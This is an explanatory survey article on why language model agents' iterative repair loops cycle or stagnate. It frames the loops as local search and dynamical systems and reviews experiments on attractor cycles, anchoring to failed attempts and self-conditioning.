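# Cycling and stagnation in iterative self-correction by language model agents

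## The repair loop as a search

A language model agent is a language model connected to software that runs the commands the model writes, makes its file edits, and returns the results to it as new text. Agents seldom finish a hard task at the first attempt. Instead they work in a repair loop, in which the agent proposes a solution, a check runs on it, and the agent revises it, repeating these steps as needed. Repair loops are most familiar from programming tools. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle of generating, validating and repairing that ends when a version passes the check or the loop reaches a fixed number of rounds. Repair loops are also used in translation, mathematics and planning.

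The loop has a fixed limit because it may not end by itself. A repair can introduce a fault that the next repair removes and the one after that puts back. Cycling occurs when the loop returns to a solution it has already visited, or to an equivalent one. Stagnation occurs when it keeps producing new versions without improving on the best one it has found. Computer scientists who design search methods have dealt with both problems for decades, and much of their vocabulary also applies to language models.

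The candidate is the program, patch, plan or answer that the agent has as its solution at a given round. The verifier is whatever judges the candidate, which may be a test suite, a compiler, a proof checker or a model asked for a verdict. The trajectory is the full sequence of the agent's thoughts, actions and observations in one run.

### One loop, round by round

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers: the middle value once the list is in order, or the mean of the two middle values if the list has an even length. The verifier is a set of three tests. The list [1, 2, 3] should give 2, the list [3, 1, 2] should also give 2, and [1, 2, 3, 4] should give 2.5. The model's first candidate is this:

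```
def median(xs):
    n = len(xs)
    return xs[n // 2]
```

`n // 2` is half the length, rounded down, and Python counts positions from zero, so the function returns the item in the middle of the list. The first test passes, but the second fails with the error message "expected 2, got 1" because the function never sorts the list. The loop then sends a new prompt containing the program, the error message and an instruction to revise the program.

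The model adds a line that sorts the list into `s` and changes the return value to `s[n // 2]`. Two tests now pass, and the remaining message is "expected 2.5, got 3". The model then changes the return value to the mean of the two middle elements, `(s[n // 2 - 1] + s[n // 2]) / 2`. This makes the third test pass but breaks the other two, which now give 1.5. In the next round, the model adds a condition that uses the mean for even lengths and `s[n // 2]` for odd lengths. All three tests pass and the loop stops.

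The number of passing tests went from one to two, back to one, and then to three. The loop did not guarantee the last step. If the prompt contains only the averaging version and the message "expected 2, got 1.5", putting `s[n // 2]` back is a sensible repair because it fixes the reported error. The next message would be "expected 2.5, got 3", and the model would restore the averaging line.

### The vocabulary of local search

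Local search is a family of methods for problems with too many possible solutions to check one by one. It starts from some solution, makes a small change, and repeats. The search space is the set of all possible solutions, here all programs the model could write. The neighbourhood of a solution is the set of solutions reachable from it in one step. The objective is the function that scores each solution, here the number of tests passed. In a repair loop, the model and its prompt generate the next candidate, so together they define the neighbourhood, and the verifier supplies the objective. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division across the whole field of multi-step problem solving. It treats the model as a source of proposals and assigns the work of validating them, rolling them back or giving up to a separate control layer.

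A local optimum is a solution that no neighbour improves on, though a better one exists further away. Suppose the candidate returns `s[n // 2]` from the sorted list, and each revision may change only one number or one operator. Every program one revision away either crashes or returns an element of the list. The third test expects 2.5, which is not an element of [1, 2, 3, 4], so none of these programs can pass it, and a search that accepts only improvements will stay at the current candidate. If the model can rewrite the whole line, it can reach `(s[(n - 1) // 2] + s[n // 2]) / 2`, which is correct for both odd and even lengths. Whether a candidate is a local optimum therefore depends on the available moves as much as on the problem.

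A plateau is a region of neighbouring solutions with equal scores. Changing `//` to `-` in the same line makes the program return `s[n - 2]`, which passes the same two tests and fails the same third one. The two versions therefore score the same, and a search can move among such ties for a long time. The problem is worse with an all-or-nothing verifier, because every failing candidate scores zero and all incorrect solutions form one plateau.

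Metaheuristics are general strategies for getting a simple search out of such places. Tabu search, for example, forbids recent moves for a while, and restarts abandon the current attempt for a new one. A plain repair loop has no such strategy. It also lacks the rule of hill climbing, the simplest form of local search, which moves only to a better neighbour. Whatever the model returns becomes the next candidate, even if it scores worse, and the score is used only to decide when to stop. This helped in the median example, where the loop reached the correct program after trying one that passed fewer tests. But a loop can also discard its best candidate without recording that it did so.

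### Cycling, stagnation and slow progress

The loop produces candidates x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and bₜ is the best score it has reached by round t. The loop cycles when some xₜ is identical or equivalent to an earlier candidate. It stagnates when bₜ stays the same over successive rounds. Because stagnation depends only on the score, a loop can stagnate without repeating a candidate.

*If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) reports a case of cycling. A small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, looked for the most important bug in a C++ program, fixed it, and then did the same with the result. In one run, the model changed the expression `l - k + 1` to `l - k`, and in the next round changed it back. Both times, it confidently criticised the expression that its own edit then inserted. The loop always took the model's most likely output, so the same program always led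 to the same revision. Once the run returned to an earlier program, it would therefore keep repeating the same cycle. A candidate or small set of candidates that a loop enters and does not leave is called an attractor. If the model samples its output at random, a loop that returns to an earlier candidate may later leave the cycle.

A repair loop can stagnate without exactly repeating a program. In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026), several code models went through five passes of repair under their own guidance. Most of their solutions came in the first two passes. After that, they kept making similar edits in the same places and got no further. A check for identical programs could miss much of this.

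Over a few trials, slow progress can look the same as stagnation. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) ran an agent through 134 household tasks in a text-based game and let it retry the ones it failed. After a large jump between the first two trials, the number of solved tasks climbed steadily over the next eleven, to 130. An otherwise similar agent that wrote no notes on its failures stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials. Giving up after a couple of trials with little gain would have been right for the agent without notes but wrong for the agent that wrote them. The definitions separate stagnation from slow progress only in hindsight, so during a run one can only predict which it is.

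### Memory, feedback and the first self-correction loops

A loop's tendency to fail in these ways depends partly on what its prompt contains. In the experiment by Wang-Lin and colleagues, the prompt held the current program and nothing about earlier versions. If such a loop always takes the model's most likely output, each step applies the same function f from programs to programs, so xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ). This also happens in practice when a user approves changes without looking at them, when the record of past versions no longer fits in the model's input, or when one agent hands a file to another without its history.

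Other loops keep a record of earlier attempts. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had one model write an answer, comment on it and rewrite it for up to four rounds, with every earlier answer and comment added to the prompt so that the model could avoid repeating its mistakes. Shinn and colleagues kept a shorter record. After a failed trial, their agent wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong, and it received the last one to three reflections in the next trial.

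The source of the verdict matters at least as much as the memory. A test suite or compiler provides information the model did not have when it wrote the candidate, while a model reviewing its own answer has only what it already knew. Self-Refine raised scores by an average of about 20 percentage points over seven tasks, many of which involved style or covering a list of requirements. On school mathematics, however, it raised GPT-4's score only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues traced this to the feedback step, where ChatGPT found nothing wrong in 94% of cases. When an outside source indicated which answers were incorrect, the gain rose above 5 points.

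In Reflexion, GPT-4 solved 60% of 50 hard Rust programming problems without any loop and 68% with the full method, in which the model wrote its own tests and software ran them. When Shinn and colleagues removed the tests but kept the reflections, the result fell to 52%. The agent could no longer tell when a program was finished, so it kept editing and made programs worse.

Later that year, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They called revision without outside feedback "intrinsic self-correction". On a sample of school mathematics problems, GPT-4 scored 95.5% at first, 91.5% after one round of reviewing its own answers and 89.0% after two. They could reproduce the gains that earlier studies had reported on such tasks only by using the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, which raised GPT-4's score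 to 97.5%. Stopping this way prevents the model from changing answers that are already right, but it can't be done when the correct answer is unknown.

That result came from 2023 models, and newer ones do better on some tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz et al., 2026) reports gains for five more recent models. The gains were by far the most consistent on satisfiability problems, which ask for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Solutions to these problems are hard to find but easy to check. Revision removed about two thirds of the initial errors on these problems and spoiled a correct answer in at most 2.1% of cases, compared with up to 13.25% on harder tests of reasoning and knowledge. A model that can check its answer to a satisfiability problem can compute the search objective itself.

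*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 open-weight models on three benchmarks and found that always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), which compared models with people revising the same kind of work, offers a plausible explanation: a prompt to reconsider supplies no new evidence, and the model's revision is much like a second attempt at the question.

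The explicit link to local search came with Xu, Deutsch and colleagues (2023), in *LLMRefine*. They worked on translation, long answers to questions and summaries, and trained a separate model to mark the errors in a text, with their type and severity. Every possible text is a state, every revision is a move, and the marked errors give the score. This let them ask a question that plain repair loops skip, namely whether to accept a revision at all. They compared three rules. One accepts everything, one accepts only improvements, and simulated annealing accepts a worse revision with a probability that shrinks as the run goes on:

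p = min(1, exp((s_new − s_old) / (n · T)))

Here s_new and s_old are the scores of the revision and the current text, n is a constant, and T is a "temperature" that falls by 10% each round. The averaging version of the median function passes one test fewer than its predecessor. With Xu and colleagues' settings (n = 4 and T = 0.8 at the start), and with scores counted in tests passed, it would be accepted with a probability of about 0.73 in the first round and 0.45 in the tenth. The rule that accepts only improvements would reject it every time.

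Simulated annealing did best overall across ten rounds, while accepting every revision peaked after a round or two and then fluctuated. At the fifth round, human judges of English-to-German translations preferred the annealed version to the always-accept version by about three to two. The margins on automatic measures were modest. All of these results are for text with a learned score, so they do not show how the rules would compare on programs with tests.

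### Where the analogy is weak

In classical local search, the designer defines the neighbourhood, meaning the set of candidates reachable in one step, and it stays fixed throughout the run. In a repair loop, the neighbourhood comes from the model's training and shifts with the wording of the prompt, and nobody can list it. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked models to alter a small program 300 times in a row, accepting every valid result. They tried 50 phrasings of the same instruction. The runs settled into a few recurring forms at speeds that varied with the phrasing and the model. Even so, in 87% of the runs, more than 93% of the alterations led back to a program structure that had already appeared. A classical operator that replaces random parts of a program did not converge in this way. Zhang saw a related effect in question answering, where more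 forceful instructions to switch answers increased harmful changes more than helpful ones.

"Local optimum" has a looser meaning in a repair loop, because a better candidate may be one easy edit away but so improbable under the model that the loop never produces it. In textbook local search the objective only ranks the neighbours, but here the verifier's error message goes back into the prompt and changes which neighbours the model generates. This is the loop's main advantage over blind search, and it disappears when the message is uninformative.

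A second difficulty is that local search relies on small steps having mostly small effects, but the size of an edit to a program does not reliably predict its effect. Deleting the sort from the median function takes a few keystrokes and changes the answer for most shuffled lists, while a complete rewrite may change no answers. In *ELMER*, Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2026) studied programs that trade on historical market data, and measured the distance between two programs as the share of moments at which they give different signals. They wanted a model that could make a low, medium or high change on request. Putting these words in the prompt, without training on measured distances, had no visible effect, with a correlation of 0.018 between the requested and actual size of the change. Training on measured distances raised the correlation to 0.31, and further training on pairs of better and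 worse examples raised it to 0.82. An instruction such as "try something completely different" is therefore weak evidence that the next candidate will be different.

The definition of cycling has the same difficulty, because it depends on which candidates count as "equivalent". Two programs can be equivalent in their text, structure or behaviour on the tests. A loop that never produces the same text twice may still constantly repeat the same test behaviour.

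The objective may also be wrong. Kiecker and colleagues concede that compilation and tests may not fully capture whether a program does what it should, and Cai and colleagues warn that a system can exploit a validator or overfit to it. The problem grows when the model writes the tests. In the Reflexion experiments, 1.4% of the programs that passed all of the model's own tests were wrong on the Python benchmark HumanEval, compared with 16.3% on another, MBPP. The loop outperformed GPT-4 alone on HumanEval but scored slightly lower on MBPP, at 77.1% against 80.1%. If the median function's test suite had contained only the two three-element lists, `s[n - 2]` would have passed, and the loop would have stopped with a function that returns the fourth smallest of five numbers.

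## How a loop without memory returns to the same program

If C(n) is the candidate program after n revisions, a loop with no memory or randomness follows the rule C(n+1) = f(C(n)), where f is the combined effect of the model and the prompt. The loop is a discrete dynamical system, in which each result becomes the next input. Adding tests does not change the form of the rule. If the tests always give the same result for the same candidate, the error message depends only on the candidate, so f can include running the tests.

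### Why one repeat is enough

Suppose the seventh revision gives the same program as the fourth, so C(7) = C(4). Then C(8) = f(C(7)) = f(C(4)) = C(5). In the same way, C(9) = C(6), and C(10) = C(7), which is C(4) again. The loop repeats these three programs in the same order until something outside it stops or changes it.

A cycle of length p is a set of p different programs that the loop visits repeatedly in a fixed order. A fixed point is a program that f leaves unchanged. The transient is the sequence of programs before the loop enters its cycle or fixed point. In the median example, if each prompt contains only the current program and its first error message, the sorted and averaging versions form a cycle of length two, and the unsorted version is a transient of length one.

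Any deterministic loop with a limit on program length must eventually repeat, because the number of possible programs is finite. This guarantee is of little practical use because that number is enormous. If f assigned each of N programs a random successor, the first repeat would come after about √(πN/2) rounds on average, which is more than a million rounds for a trillion programs.

Language models repeat far sooner. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had four models rephrase single sentences 50 times, with only the latest version in each prompt. Under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely next piece of text, the chains typically reached a fixed point or a short cycle within a few steps. Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Unlike a random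 function, f therefore sends a great many inputs to a small number of outputs.

Greedy decoding is also not perfectly deterministic. *Chaos in reason* (2026) cites evidence that rounding errors, and the way a graphics processor groups requests, can make the same prompt produce different outputs, so a real loop may occasionally leave a cycle. Wang-Lin and colleagues checked that their greedy runs stayed deterministic, but could not guarantee that someone repeating them would get identical results.

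### What random sampling changes

If the model samples its output, the current program determines only the probabilities of the next one. The loop is then a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current state. When the loop returns to an earlier program, it may not repeat what followed, but each possible next program is as likely as it was the first time.

Those odds can still keep the loop in a few states. For example, two programs might mostly lead to each other, with a 2% chance in each round that the loop leaves the pair and, once it has left, a 20% chance in each round that it returns. The loop then stays with the pair for 50 rounds on average and is away for 5, so it spends about 91% of its time on two programs. Each time away may produce a new program, so the number of distinct programs can keep rising even though most rounds repeat an earlier one.

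Geng and colleagues' longer runs were similar. They had GPT-4o-mini rephrase 450 sentences 500 times each, with moderate randomness. Each chain produced an average of 104 to 163 distinct sentences, depending on the source collection. In the last 50 rounds, 66% to 76% of the chains still produced at least one sentence they had not produced before. Yet the researchers estimated that a core of about ten sentences would make up 62% to 74% of a typical chain's output in the long run. That estimate is rough because the chains had not settled into a steady pattern even after 500 rounds.

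Sampling affects some models more than others. In sampled runs that began with the same sentence about a prologue, Llama-3.1-8B kept adding to the sentence, and by the fiftieth round it was a long account of how the prologue prepares the reader for later events. Qwen2.5-7B was still switching between "begin" and "start" at that point. Sampling is almost the same as taking the most likely output when nearly all of the probability lies on that output.

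A strict attractor in a Markov chain would be a set of states that the chain can never leave once it enters. Sampled loops rarely have one, and researchers who study these loops generally use the word more loosely, for a small set of programs or texts that the loop seldom leaves.

### Why so many cycles have two steps

Some tasks are reversible, meaning that the previous text is itself a good answer to the next request. If B is a paraphrase of A, then A is a paraphrase of B. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, tested what this does to a loop by having eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds. They measured how closely each version resembled the one two rounds earlier:

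τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

Here Tᵢ is the text after round i, and d is the edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, scaled between 0 and 1. Perfect alternation between two texts gives τ = 1. GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Llama-3-70B 0.60, so most of these cycles are approximate, with the text alternating between two groups of similar sentences.

Wang and colleagues also measured how likely a model was to produce the earlier text from the later one. This backward step was improbable at first, but over successive rounds it became almost as likely as the forward step, as one would expect if each text were becoming the model's preferred paraphrase of the other. They found τ between 0.65 and 0.87 on four other reversible tasks: polishing a text, clarifying it, making it more formal, and translating it back and forth.

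The alternation persisted under random switching between four prompts and between four models, and higher temperatures (more random sampling) weakened it only somewhat before the text became nonsense. Replacing words with synonyms in 5% of the text after each round lowered τ from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. When Wang and colleagues added the previous paraphrase to the prompt alongside the current one and required the next version to differ from both, the loop produced a three-step cycle. A loop that uses two versions is still memoryless if the pair is treated as its state, so a short memory rules out the shortest cycles but leaves longer ones possible.

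Naming things in a program is a reversible task too. If `count` and `total` are both good names for a variable, a model that must improve the naming can justify changing either into the other. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to rewrite 230 Java files over five rounds without changing what the code does. Each request was independent of the earlier ones. With a general instruction to improve readability, the model left 45% of lines unchanged in the first round and 92% in the fifth. When the instruction stressed the names of variables and functions, renaming still affected around 20% of lines in the later rounds, and the model sometimes switched back and forth between a few similar names.

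Peitek and colleagues attribute this to the lack of context. Several names are plausible, and nothing in the prompt shows that the model has already considered and replaced one of them. Comments were less of a problem. When the instruction stressed them, most changes came in the first round, though some back-and-forth still appeared in files whose comments had been missing or meaningless at the start.

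### How bug-fixing loops come to rest

Bug fixing should be irreversible, because turning a correct program into a faulty one is not a repair. A model with accurate verdicts would make each fix once and then stop. Wang-Lin and colleagues tested how far this holds when a model has only its own verdict. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B on 20 programming-contest problems, with 40 submitted C++ programs for each. The programs were typically about 40 lines long, and some were correct and others incorrect. An average of 23 hidden tests per problem determined whether a program was correct, but the models never saw the results. Greedy runs stopped at the first repeated program, and sampled runs continued for up to 100 rounds.

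They compared two ways of making a change. In one, the model wrote a few sentences of reasoning, named the most important bug, and gave a search-and-replace edit with the exact lines to find and their replacements. In the other, it returned the whole corrected file.

At some of the resulting fixed points, the model reports that there is no bug, as a user would hope. Others are breakdowns. The model may quote lines that are not in the program, so the software cannot apply the edit and the program stays the same. It may replace lines with identical ones, as Gemini did after flagging a `break` statement as misplaced. Its output may also degenerate into repeating the same phrase.

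A loop can therefore get stuck on a program that the model still describes as faulty. Under greedy decoding the failure is permanent, because an unchanged program produces the same prompt, which produces the same failed edit. A retry can help only if it adds an error message or some randomness.

Search-and-replace edits, which coding tools such as Aider use, led to many more and much longer cycles than whole-file rewrites. The loops also took longer to reach an attractor, and their output degenerated more often. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a model rewriting the whole file can keep its logic consistent, whereas a local edit may need another edit to compensate for it. They also suspect that the model often represents only one of the many correct ways to write a given program. A rewrite can produce that version directly, but local edits have to work on someone else's version, where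 the model may treat harmless differences as errors.

To rule out the written reasoning as the cause, they ran whole-file rewrites preceded by the same reasoning, and they attribute the cycling to the edits. But the search-and-replace prompt let the model fix only one bug per round, so their comparison doesn't separate the effect of the edit format from that of the step size. A prompt that allowed several local edits per round might cycle less.

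Some of the cycles contained both correct and incorrect programs. Suppose a two-step cycle gives a correct program after every even round and an incorrect one after every odd round. The loop would then return working code if it stopped after ten rounds but broken code if it stopped after eleven. The loop cannot tell the two programs apart, but running the tests once on each program in the cycle would identify the correct one.

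### The tendency to edit

Wang-Lin and colleagues also looked for the source of these needless edits in the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, the lists of numbers that represent the text at each layer of the model. In a separate prompt, they asked the model whether a program contained a bug, allowing only Y or N as an answer. They kept the programs for which one answer had a probability above 0.9. For each layer, they then subtracted the average activations for the N programs from the average for the Y programs.

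The result, v, is a steering vector, a direction that an experimenter can add to the model's activations h while it works. The number γ sets the strength:

h_steered = h + γv

With γ = −0.5 at layer 22, the loop stopped editing altogether, so every submission stayed as it was, whether correct or incorrect. With γ = 0.5, there were slightly more rounds of bug fixing, but the runs tended to end early because the model tried to replace lines that did not exist. In a small example, the unsteered model corrected the typo in a program that prints "Hello, Word!", while with γ = −0.7 it declared the text correct. Given the proper "Hello, World!" program and γ = 0.7, it wrote both that the program was correct and that it contained a bug.

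Two checks suggest that the vector captured more than the model's preparation to write the letter Y or N. In layers 19 to 22, where the vector separated the two groups of programs best, it was no closer to the direction that favours Y over N than a random vector would be. Adding the vector also changed the number of issues the model reported in a different task, where the answer was a list of counts.

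The vector comes from the model's own confident verdicts, not from whether the programs had bugs. It changes how readily the model edits, but there is no sign that it helps the model tell correct programs from incorrect ones. With search-and-replace edits, both models broke correct programs far more often than they repaired incorrect ones, so a loop that edits less would do better on code that is mostly right but worse on code that needs repair.

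The wording of the request may also contribute, since asking for the most important bug can lead the model to find one. Peitek and colleagues asked only for readability, and when they later ran the existing unit tests for 154 of their files, the pass rate fell by less than 1% per round. But GPT-5.1 is a much stronger model than the two that Wang-Lin and colleagues used, and the programs were different too, so the gap between the results can't be attributed to the prompt alone.

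### How much of the space a loop explores

A loop may avoid exact repeats and still produce programs that differ very little. Gurkan and colleagues designed an experiment to measure this, in which models altered a small program 300 times in a row. The programs control an agent on a grid and are written in a tiny language with instructions such as IF, WHILE and TURN_LEFT. The researchers counted the distinct programs in each chain and the distinct "skeletons", which keep a program's control structure but replace its specific actions, directions and conditions with placeholders. For example, `IF(IS_WALL(FORWARD), TURN_LEFT, MOVE_FORWARD)` has the skeleton `IF(PRED(DIR), ACTION, ACTION)`. Changing TURN_LEFT to TURN_RIGHT gives a new program with the same skeleton.

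The main experiment ran 150 chains with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, one for each combination of 50 prompts and three starting programs. The median chain visited about 10 skeletons in 300 steps. The 93% figure for repeated structures is based on the 87% of chains that visited fewer than 20 skeletons. The classical operator, which replaces random parts of a program, comes from genetic programming, the field that evolves programs by random variation and selection. Its chains averaged about 143 skeletons and 270 distinct programs, so the language allowed much more variety than the model's chains showed.

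The model-driven chains stayed in one small group of programs for dozens of steps, jumped to a quite different group, and got stuck again, rather than narrowing smoothly. This is the behavior expected of a Markov chain with several sets of states that it seldom leaves. One chain alternated between two versions of the program for most of the 300 steps.

Some prompts did much better. "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" averaged 269 programs and 140 skeletons over 30 runs, about the same as random replacement. "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" averaged 52 programs but only 1.7 skeletons. These two results fit the plain meaning of the instructions, but others are harder to explain. With the same small program as the starting point, a request for "a change to the existing structure" produced 28 distinct programs, while a request for "structural changes"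 produced 124.

In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) likewise found that the prompt alone can change how the same model behaves in a loop. Anyone who wants a prompt to keep a search moving would have to test it in the loop.

The choice of model mattered just as much. Gurkan and colleagues tried seven model configurations with four of the prompts. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning switched on, so that it worked through the problem before answering, produced as many as 301 programs and 225 skeletons. It kept finding new programs at almost every step, even with a prompt that had led to strong convergence in Gemini. At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs, all with the same skeleton. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite also explored more with reasoning than without it. Gurkan and colleagues ran each combination of model and prompt only once,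 so the ranking of individual models is uncertain. Reasoning helped in both models that they tested with and without it. If this holds more widely, the median of 10 skeletons probably overstates the problem for agents built on reasoning models.

More variety does not necessarily improve repair, either. Replacing parts of a program at random produces many structures, but most of them would be useless. A correct fix may change only one direction or condition and leave the skeleton as it was. The 93% figure measures how rarely the model tries a new structure, which is a serious limitation only when the old structure can't solve the problem.

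Different starting points may also lead to the same attractor. Peitek and colleagues made two altered copies of each Java file, one with meaningless names and comments and one with no comments. After five rounds with the general instruction, the original and both copies had grown from an average of 56 lines of code to about 73, and from about three functions to six. They interpret this as convergence on the model's standard for readable code.

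Their similarity scores support a weaker conclusion. The original and the copy without comments had identical code, so their score started at 0.98, but it fell to about 0.87. The other pairs started at 0.85 and also ended near 0.87. The model gave all the versions a common style, but it made the two nearly identical files less similar in the process. In the terms used above, five rounds brought the versions to the same region but not to the same fixed point.

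### What tests, selection and history would change

These experiments isolate the model's own tendencies by removing most of what a practical repair loop contains. No model received test results, and no rule rejected revisions that made the program worse. The prompts contained no history, except in the variant where Wang and colleagues added one earlier paraphrase.

Tests give the loop a sound stopping condition, and the outside information they provide should eliminate many of the needless edits. However, the loop can still cycle among programs that fail. The median example does so even though every prompt contains an accurate error message, because each message concerns only one of the tests.

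*Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) reports the same pattern on a larger scale. It studies the repair of configuration files for cloud services, using an automatic checker to look for security problems. In about a quarter of the transitions between rounds, a check that had passed began to fail. Of 2,639 such regressions in the standard setting, 36.6% later reversed, usually in the next round. The three checks that most often flipped back and forth all concerned access permissions. There, the model appeared to move between versions that each satisfied a different subset of the checks.

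Selection can prevent cycling. If the loop keeps a revision only when it passes more tests than the current candidate, the score rises with every accepted change, so the loop can never return to a candidate it has left. But if the loop is deterministic and has no memory, it stagnates after the first rejection, because the prompt is unchanged and the model proposes the same revision again. Sampling makes other proposals possible, though they may come from the same few structures. If the loop also accepts ties, it can cycle among candidates with equal scores. Gurkan and colleagues suggest that selection could push a model out of its attractors, but they did not test this.

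Including every earlier candidate in the prompt removes the mathematical reason for repetition. The state of the loop is then the whole record, which grows with each round and so never recurs. The model may still produce an earlier program again, but the next prompt will differ from the one that followed it the first time, so whether the loop repeats depends on how the model uses the record.

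## Why agents that can see their past attempts still repeat them

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text based on its context, which is everything in its input. A record of past attempts changes these probabilities but sets none of them to zero. In the median example, the model could write the averaging version again even if the prompt included that version with the note "this failed, do not use it". Ruling a candidate out completely, as tabu search does, requires software outside the model.

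Seeing a failed attempt may even make an agent more likely to repeat it. Models train on documents that reuse their own names, phrases and structures, so they learn to continue a text in the way it began. A repair prompt may contain forty lines of failed code and only a six-word note rejecting it. In several experiments, the failed code influenced the model more than the note did.

### Imitating earlier mistakes

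*Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) had already reported this effect in ordinary text generation: the more often a sentence has appeared in the context, the more likely a model is to produce it again. For sentences that were likely from the start, the probability levelled off at a high value after only a few repetitions. The paper calls this self-reinforcement, and it helps explain how a model that always takes the most likely output can get stuck on one sentence.

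Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether models imitate mistakes as well as wording. They gave each model a list that paired five-letter words with numbers. In each turn, the model received one word and added that word's number to a running total. The researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong. They scored only whether the model updated its latest total correctly, so an inherited wrong total did not count as a new mistake. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at the hundredth turn. The researchers call this self-conditioning. Larger models handled long histories better, but not histories that contained errors. Keeping only the most recent turns helped, which is one argument for clearing the context.

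To see how common self-conditioning is in realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed agent runs. They estimated that 48% of failures in ALFWorld, the household game from the Reflexion experiments, resembled self-conditioning. The figures were 33% for WebShop, a shopping benchmark, and 20% for GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. These estimates are rough because the researchers looked for runs that kept repeating earlier mistakes, and an agent can do that for other reasons, such as a misleading note or a vague error message.

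*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) isolated the copying in a simpler task. A small model, Qwen3-8B, processed a long series of records, numbering each one, and made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one number in the model's past output by ten. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number, although the correct sequence up to that point was still in its context. When a reminder of the true count came before every later message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20 runs.

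A repair prompt usually states that the earlier attempt was wrong, which might counteract the tendency to repeat it. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) tested this with three small code models from the Qwen2.5-Coder family. The models attempted 378 short Python tasks, with up to eight retries on each one they failed. Some retries used only the original prompt, which Verma calls blind resampling. Others added the failed program along with either a bare notice that it was incorrect, its test output, or its test output and an instruction to diagnose the failure before rewriting.

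When the prompt included the failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% under blind resampling, where the model retries without seeing that attempt. Verma calls this anchoring. The smallest model solved 74.9% of the tasks with blind resampling and 68.8% with each of the other methods. Showing the model test output made no measurable difference compared with only telling it that the program had failed. Prompt length does not seem to be the cause, since adding solved examples from other tasks had no measurable effect. Asking the model to diagnose the failure weakened the anchoring, but it used several times as much text and never beat blind resampling by a significant margin.

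The code around a fault can also lead a model to repeat it. In *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (2026), software cut out the lines most likely to contain the bug, and a model filled the gap. The model restored exactly the same lines in 48.9% of attempts, whereas blind resampling reproduced the program in 10.2%. The remaining code strongly implies the missing lines, including their mistake. This may partly explain why Wang-Lin and colleagues saw more cycling with search-and-replace edits than with whole-file rewrites.

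Most of these models answered without reasoning first. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not self-condition, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The models' reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may explain the result.

Reasoning gives less protection when the context contains a failed attempt at the same problem, as Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, found with 11 reasoning models. They chose problems that strong open-weight models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. The prompt contained either no draft or one or two incorrect drafts, which the model had to check before writing its own solution. On 21 problems from a 2025 mathematics tournament, accuracy changed as follows:

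| Model | No draft | One incorrect draft | Two incorrect drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 36.9% | 41.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% | 24.7% |

Telling the models explicitly that the draft was wrong did not restore the lost accuracy on most benchmarks. When Cheng and colleagues looked only at responses in which the model itself had judged the draft incorrect, the two Nemotron models recovered, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than with no draft. Rejecting an attempt therefore seems to be a separate ability from avoiding its influence.

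The researchers used the Game of 24, a puzzle in which players combine four numbers into an expression equal to 24, to see what the models took from the drafts. Each expression forms a tree of operations, so the researchers could count the changes needed to turn one solution into another. Solutions written after seeing a wrong draft were closer in structure to that draft than solutions written without it. In a separate test, GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate as it repeatedly revised its own answers, while a majority vote over independent attempts improved.

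These results are compatible with the running-total experiment, where a reasoning model needs only the latest total and can ignore every older answer. In a repair loop, the failed attempt concerns the problem at hand and the model has to read it, which is closer to the situation that Cheng and colleagues tested. Unlike in a repair loop, however, the drafts in their main comparison came from a fixed set of models, so they were often not the tested model's own work, and they came without test output.

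### Wrong diagnoses stored as memory

Agents that write notes about their failures can carry a mistaken explanation from one attempt to the next. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, looked for this in the public logs of the Reflexion household tasks, where GPT-3.5 Turbo had up to 15 trials at each task. They measured how often the agent's notes repeated themselves, using the Reflection Repetition Rate (RRR):

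RRR = (reflections that nearly copy an earlier one) / (all reflections after the first)

A reflection counts as a near copy if a standard text comparison rates its similarity to an earlier one at 0.85 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1. If an agent wrote five reflections, and the third and fifth were near copies of earlier ones, the RRR would be 2/4, or 0.5. Dixit and colleagues call a memory "frozen" when its RRR is 0.5 or higher.

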